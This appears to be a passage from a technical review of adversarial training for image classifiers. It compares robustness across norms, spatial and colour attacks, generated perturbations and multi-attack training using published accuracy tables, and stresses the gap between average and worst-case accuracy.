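*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) distinguishes two ways to combine the results of several attacks. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under each attack. Worst-case accuracy, or union accuracy, is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, as in AutoAttack.

Worst-case accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is often far lower. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested one CIFAR-10 network with twelve attacks. Its accuracy averaged 51.63% across the attacks and was 26.57% under the most effective one, but its worst-case accuracy was 8.36% because the attacks fooled it on different images. An attacker who could choose among the twelve for each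 image would succeed on more than nine images in ten.

Many studies report no worst-case accuracy. The lowest single result then gives an upper limit on it.

### A different attack algorithm

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2019) added a triplet loss to the label losses on clean and attacked images. The triplet loss pulls the network's outputs for an attacked image towards its outputs for the clean original, and away from its outputs for a real image of the class that the network assigned to the attacked image. They trained some networks on FGSM and three related gradient attacks, some on C&W (which looks for the smallest change that causes an error), and some on a mixture.

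The networks trained on gradient attacks had almost no robustness to C&W, while those trained on C&W resisted FGSM fairly well. Mixed training came close to the specialised networks on both attacks. Li, Yi and colleagues conclude that C&W is the stronger attack and reveals more about the decision boundary. It may also matter that C&W has no fixed budget, so it can enlarge the perturbation until the attack succeeds. Their plots show each attack separately, without an average or a worst case.

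C&W is sometimes an easier test than FGSM. Li, Yi and colleagues also added the triplet loss to a defence that randomly alters its input, and tested it with attacks that ignored the random step. On ImageNet, one such network had a 30.5% error rate under FGSM but only 2.6% under C&W. As in the purifier tests, this is probably because C&W makes smaller changes to the image, which are easier to remove.

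#### Generated perturbations

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) replaces the training attack with a generator that turns random numbers into a perturbation of at most 8/255. The generator learns to increase the distance between the features of clean and perturbed batches. The classifier learns to reduce both that distance (the feature loss) and the cross-entropy on the perturbed images (the label loss). Its training includes no PGD or C&W examples.

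The table compares this method with PGD training on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN is an attack that uses a generator of its own.

| Test | PGD training | Generated perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.25% | 94.17% |
| FGSM | 62.64% | 79.99% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 49.67% | 69.02% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.33% | 65.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.91% | 57.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% | 48.62% |
| C&W, 20 steps | 46.99% | 41.21% |
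| C&W, 100 steps | 46.54% | 27.54% |
| AdvGAN | 84.98% | 72.44% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 53.67% | 57.70% |
| Lowest | 45.29% | 27.54% |

Training on generated perturbations gives a higher average than PGD training but a much lower worst result. The higher average depends on including the two shortest PGD attacks. Without them, PGD training averages 55.4% and training on generated perturbations averages 54.6%.

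Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 barely affects the PGD-trained network but lowers the other network's accuracy by 9 points under PGD and 14 under C&W. Attacks of more than 100 steps would probably lower it further. The feature term does help, at least against short attacks. When the classifier trained without it, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to 24.55%.

#### Changing the training attack

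*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) combines a label term, a feature term and a reconstruction loss. Its network splits an image's features into robust features, non-robust features, and features that reveal whether the image is clean or attacked. The feature term aligns the robust features of the clean and attacked versions of an image. The reconstruction loss trains the network to rebuild the features as they were before the split, using all three parts. For an attacked image, the target is that image's own features, so this loss preserves information but does not train the network to restore a clean image.

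They trained versions of the network on different attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.52% | 66.81% | 57.97% | 55.39% | 53.64% |
| C&W | 80.17% | 65.51% | 57.79% | 56.02% | 51.60% |
| PGD with the DLR loss | 87.20% | 69.61% | 63.28% | 50.98% | 48.30% |

Training with DLR, a scale-free loss on logits, gives the highest accuracy on clean images and against FGSM and PGD, but the lowest against AutoAttack. Its average accuracy against FGSM, PGD and C&W is 61.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary PGD training, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 5 points lower than that of PGD training. Against AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network is less than a point ahead of the TRADES network in the same comparison, which has 52.70% accuracy.

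The network can also detect attacked images, so Wang, Deng and colleagues propose sending images it judges clean to an ordinary classifier. This raises clean accuracy to 96.20%, and the detector is almost perfect on the attack images in their test. But an unfamiliar attack that escaped detection would reach the ordinary classifier, which has no defence against it.

#### Smoothed features

A guarantee on features does not depend on the attack used in training. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) smooths an encoder's features instead of the predicted class, by averaging the feature vectors over many noisy copies of an image. It keeps the encoder frozen and adds a denoiser before it and a small correction network after it. Both modules train only on Gaussian noise and need no labels. The denoiser uses a pixel loss and a feature loss, and the correction network uses feature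 losses.

Let S be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image. For any attack with an L2 length of at most ε, the similarity between the smoothed attacked features and the clean features is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9, S is 0.95. The guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for an attack of length 0.25 and 0.48 for one of length 0.5.

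For CLIP at this noise level, the two added modules raised the average distance within which the similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoder directly and counted how many images kept a similarity above 0.5:

| L2 budget | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 34.2% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 8, the encoder looks fairly robust when tested only with PGD, but APGD succeeds on nearly every image. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers only much smaller changes.

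A similarity of 0.5 is also weak evidence about the predicted class. Suppose a CLIP image has a cosine of 0.25 with the correct prompt and 0.23 with the runner-up, and the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. By the paper's formula for retrieval, the attacked and clean features need a similarity above 0.9995 to guarantee that the correct prompt stays ahead.

### A different norm or budget

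Tramèr and Boneh use a simple classification task to show why protection in one norm can rule out protection in another. The class y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time. Many weak features each have a small mean with the same sign as y and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.02y. Each is almost useless alone, but their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. Two attackers can do very different things to these features:

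- An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move the sum's mean from 200 to −200, but can hardly change the strong feature.
- An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of all absolute changes, can use a budget of 2 to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same budget can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the L-infinity attack but fails against the L1 attack, and the reverse is true for one that relies on the weak features.

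Combining both kinds of feature doesn't help. After the L-infinity attack, an example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the L1 attack, examples of class −1 have the same distribution. Since a classifier can't distinguish the two cases, its chance of being right in one equals its chance of being wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over both attacks is therefore at most 50%, no better than always guessing the same class.

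Real images need not behave like this, and the measured conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once, and the error rates were usually 5 to 10 points higher than in networks trained for a single attack. The true difference may be larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention random restarts for these tests, and restarts could lower the accuracies.

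The failure on MNIST was more serious. A network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity gradient attacks appeared to resist all three, but attacks that need no gradient lowered its accuracy to 52%. From the L-infinity attacks, the network had learned features that mask gradients in the other norms, which made the L1 and L2 training attacks too weak for it to learn much from them. Gradient masking can therefore arise even when every training attack takes many steps.

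#### Transfer between L2 and L-infinity

Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD in either the L2 or the L-infinity norm and tested them in both. The budgets were 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

| Training attack | Accuracy under L2 | Accuracy under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 70.02% | 29.38% |
| L-infinity | 59.36% | 50.98% |

L-infinity training carries over to attacks not used in training better than L2 training does, largely because its budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. It still scores 11 points lower than L2 training on the L2 test.

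Wang, Deng and colleagues claim that their network's robustness transfers better from L-infinity training to an L2 version of C&W. On Tiny ImageNet, their network had 28.29% accuracy under this attack, compared with 4.11% for TRADES and 5.90% for the discriminator method AFD. On CIFAR-100, however, it had 24.31% and AFD had 25.33%, so its advantage over AFD depends on the dataset.

Baytaş and Deb report that their network remains robust to 20-step PGD at 20/255, two and a half times the training budget. But longer attacks greatly reduced its accuracy even at 8/255, so the 20-step test probably also misses many perturbations at 20/255 that would cause misclassification.

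### Spatial shifts, colour and weather

Robustness to spatial and L-infinity attacks can conflict, as robustness to different norms can. In the same classification task, Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker hide the strong feature by moving it to one of N positions. For example, N is 49 if the attacker can shift an image by up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier can resist this spatial attack by ignoring all N positions, but it must then rely on the weak features, which an L-infinity attack can reverse. As N grows, the highest possible average accuracy over the two attacks approaches 50%.

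Standard adversarial training gives little protection against spatial attacks. Dai and colleagues' twelve attacks include StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances, ReColor, which alters colours, and one that adds simulated snow. The snow is chosen to cause errors, rather than added at random as in corruption benchmarks.

They also tested added penalties on the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of a changed version. One penalty uses an attacked image and is therefore similar to TRADES. The others use Gaussian or uniform noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

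| Training attack | Added penalty | Clean | Training attack | Spatial | Recolouring | Snow | Average of 12 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 24.59% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| L2 | Attacked | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 28.71% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| L2 | Gaussian | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 58.32% | 25.69% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
| L2 | Uniform | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 26.67% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
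| L-infinity | None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 36.79% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| L-infinity | Attacked | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 61.02% | 37.94% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| L-infinity | Gaussian | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 70.49% | 35.80% | 52.06% | 6.28% |
| L-infinity | Uniform | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% | 33.40% | 51.63% | 8.36% |

L2 training without a penalty has an average accuracy of 44.25% across the twelve attacks, but a worst-case accuracy of 0.10%. The average is this high because several of the attacks are weak. For example, one that imitates a digital glitch leaves accuracy at 80.30%.

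All three penalties help most against spatial shifts and recolouring, and make little difference against snow. The noise penalties reduce accuracy under the training attack by up to 10 points, while the attacked penalty does not. Worst-case accuracy stays below 9% in every row.

#### Why a logit penalty might carry over

Dai and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average of the largest logit shifts that two attacks can cause. Apart from a small sampling term, the difference between the average losses under the two attacks is at most

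M · (s₁ + s₂)

where M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits. If s₁ is 3 for an L2 attack and s₂ is 6 for a spatial attack, the bound is 9M. A penalty that reduces s₁ to 1 lowers the bound only to 7M, because training on L2 attacks does not directly control s₂. The bound therefore does not explain the gain against spatial attacks unless the penalty also happens to reduce s₂.

The gain is somewhat uncertain. The tests use parts of AutoAttack for the two norms but only a 20-step search for spatial shifts and recolouring, where the gains are largest. Earlier penalties on logits made weak attacks miss adversarial inputs that stronger attacks could find, and the same effect may explain some of the gain here.

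#### Perceptual budgets and generated variations

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses feature distance to define the attacker's budget. The attacker may choose any image x′ for which

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε

where φ(x) lists the normalised activations of a network at several layers. This distance, known as LPIPS, is meant to match human judgements of similarity. The set it allows can include a small shift of the whole picture, which changes many pixels by a lot but looks almost the same. Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, then minimises the label loss on the worst image found in this set.

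Poursaeed and colleagues instead search for adversarial images with StyleGAN, a generator with separate settings for style and fine detail. Their method, generative adversarial training (GAT), uses the classifier's gradient to adjust these settings, usually for 2 to 10 steps. It adjusts the settings for different groups of layers separately to produce coarse and fine variations. The classifier trains with a label loss on equal numbers of clean and altered images. As in Rob-GAN, the generator only supplies training data.

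The majority label from human raters matched the intended label for 99.2% of the altered images. The next table gives accuracy on LSUN, a dataset of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. The mean covers only attacks not used in training, and the lowest figure is the minimum across all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Generated | Mean, unseen | Lowest |
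|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| PAT | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| GAT | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 78.4% | 42.1% | 28.9% |

PAT and GAT transfer far better than training on a single narrow kind of change. GAT has the higher mean on unseen attacks partly because PAT's mean includes the attack GAT trained on. On PGD, spatial shifts and recolouring, which neither method trained on, GAT averages 46.5% and PAT 43.0%.

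GAT is also slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary classifier (88.9%), while PAT is 16.5 points less accurate. The study doesn't report worst-case accuracy or AutoAttack results, so accuracy in the worst case may be well below the lowest figures in the table.

#### On-manifold training

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) reached a less hopeful conclusion about generated variations. The paper describes natural images as lying on a manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. To stay near this set, its attack encodes an image as a short list of numbers, changes each number by at most 0.3, and decodes the result. On-manifold training then applies the label loss to the decoded images.

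This training reduced errors on clean test images, especially when there were few training images. Robustness to ordinary PGD at a budget of 0.3 was largely unrelated to clean accuracy, and only training on ordinary attacked images clearly improved that robustness. The reason seems to be that ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold at almost a right angle, so training on changes along the manifold would teach the network little about these examples.

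GAT's 39.4% under PGD seems to conflict with this. GAT's training images may be closer to what PGD produces, because StyleGAN can vary fine detail at every layer, whereas Stutz and colleagues used a code of only ten numbers for their learned manifolds. The PGD attacks may also differ in strength. Stutz and colleagues found that combining on-manifold and ordinary adversarial training improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. They plot each attack's success rate separately and give no average or worst case across attacks.

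#### Removing information about the attack

A purifier can also be trained to discard whatever distinguishes one attack from another. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* trains an encoder against a discriminator that learns to identify the attack from the features. A penalty also pulls the features for every attack towards the same Gaussian distribution. A decoder then rebuilds the clean image, and is trained with squared pixel error and a second discriminator that discourages blur. The method, called ARN, has a feature term and a generator term but no label term.

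ARN trained on clean images and two versions of PGD, one targeted and one untargeted. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, converted from the published error rates:

| Test | PGD training | Denoiser of Liao and colleagues | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.14% | 89.59% | 91.79% |
| PGD, seen in training | 48.98% | 60.56% | 61.34% |
| AutoAttack | 46.34% | 57.66% | 61.06% |
| AutoAttack, larger budget | 38.35% | 41.59% | 47.36% |
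| Spatial shifts | 55.14% | 57.11% | 63.19% |
| Wasserstein attack | 59.68% | 62.33% | 75.83% |

The Wasserstein attack moves brightness between nearby pixels. ARN outperforms the older denoiser by less than 1 point on the PGD attack used in training and by up to 13.5 points on unseen attacks, as expected from ARN's design.

The absolute accuracies are probably too high. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues keeps 57.66% accuracy under AutoAttack here, although PGD through that denoiser had lowered ImageNet accuracy to 0%, so these attacks most likely did not account for the purifiers. The spatial attack also looks weak, because it left the PGD-trained network with 55.14% accuracy, whereas the same type of attack left 6.34% in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

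Here too, an average can hide a weak result against one attack. On MNIST, ARN averages about 90% accuracy over seven unseen attacks at the standard budgets, but its accuracy against the Wasserstein attack is 74.2%.

### Training on several kinds of attack

If one attack does not cover the others, a network can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh propose either averaging the label loss over all attacks or using only the most harmful attack for each image. Dai and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with cheaper alternatives, testing on L2, spatial, L-infinity and recolouring attacks:

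| Training | Attacks used | Clean | Average of 4 | Worst case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss | L2 | 91.17% | 36.28% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
| Label loss and strong attacked penalty | L2 | 89.43% | 54.38% | 31.27% | 17.2 |
| Average loss over attacks | All four | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| Random attack for each batch | All four | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| Most harmful attack for each image | All four | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
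| Attacks introduced in turn, with penalty | All four | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

Four of the methods have average accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but their worst-case accuracies range from 30.39% to 37.44%. Introducing the attacks in turn gives the highest average accuracy, and training on the most harmful attack gives the highest worst-case accuracy.

Surprisingly, the network in the second row trained only on L2 attacks but matches two methods that trained on all four. Its penalty had twice the weight used in the twelve-attack tests, and its accuracy under spatial shifts was 48.23%, compared with 17.44% in those tests. The doubts about the 20-step spatial test also apply here. Worst-case accuracy also depends on which attacks are included. With the weaker penalty, L2 training had a worst-case accuracy of only 5.94% over the twelve attacks.

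Training a model on a new attack can reduce its protection against an earlier one. Fine-tuning on spatial shifts alone lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.70% to 45.45% without the penalty and from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. Noise penalties helped in initial training but often lowered worst-case accuracy when used during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all attacks from the start worked better than introducing them in turn.

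Even worst-case accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one method per image. Tramèr and Boneh also studied attackers who split their budget between two methods. They proved that mixing two norm-based attacks does no more damage to a linear classifier than choosing the better of the two, and they found much the same on their CIFAR-10 networks. But mixing a small L-infinity change with a small rotation or shift did more damage than choosing the better one, both in theory and on trained networks.
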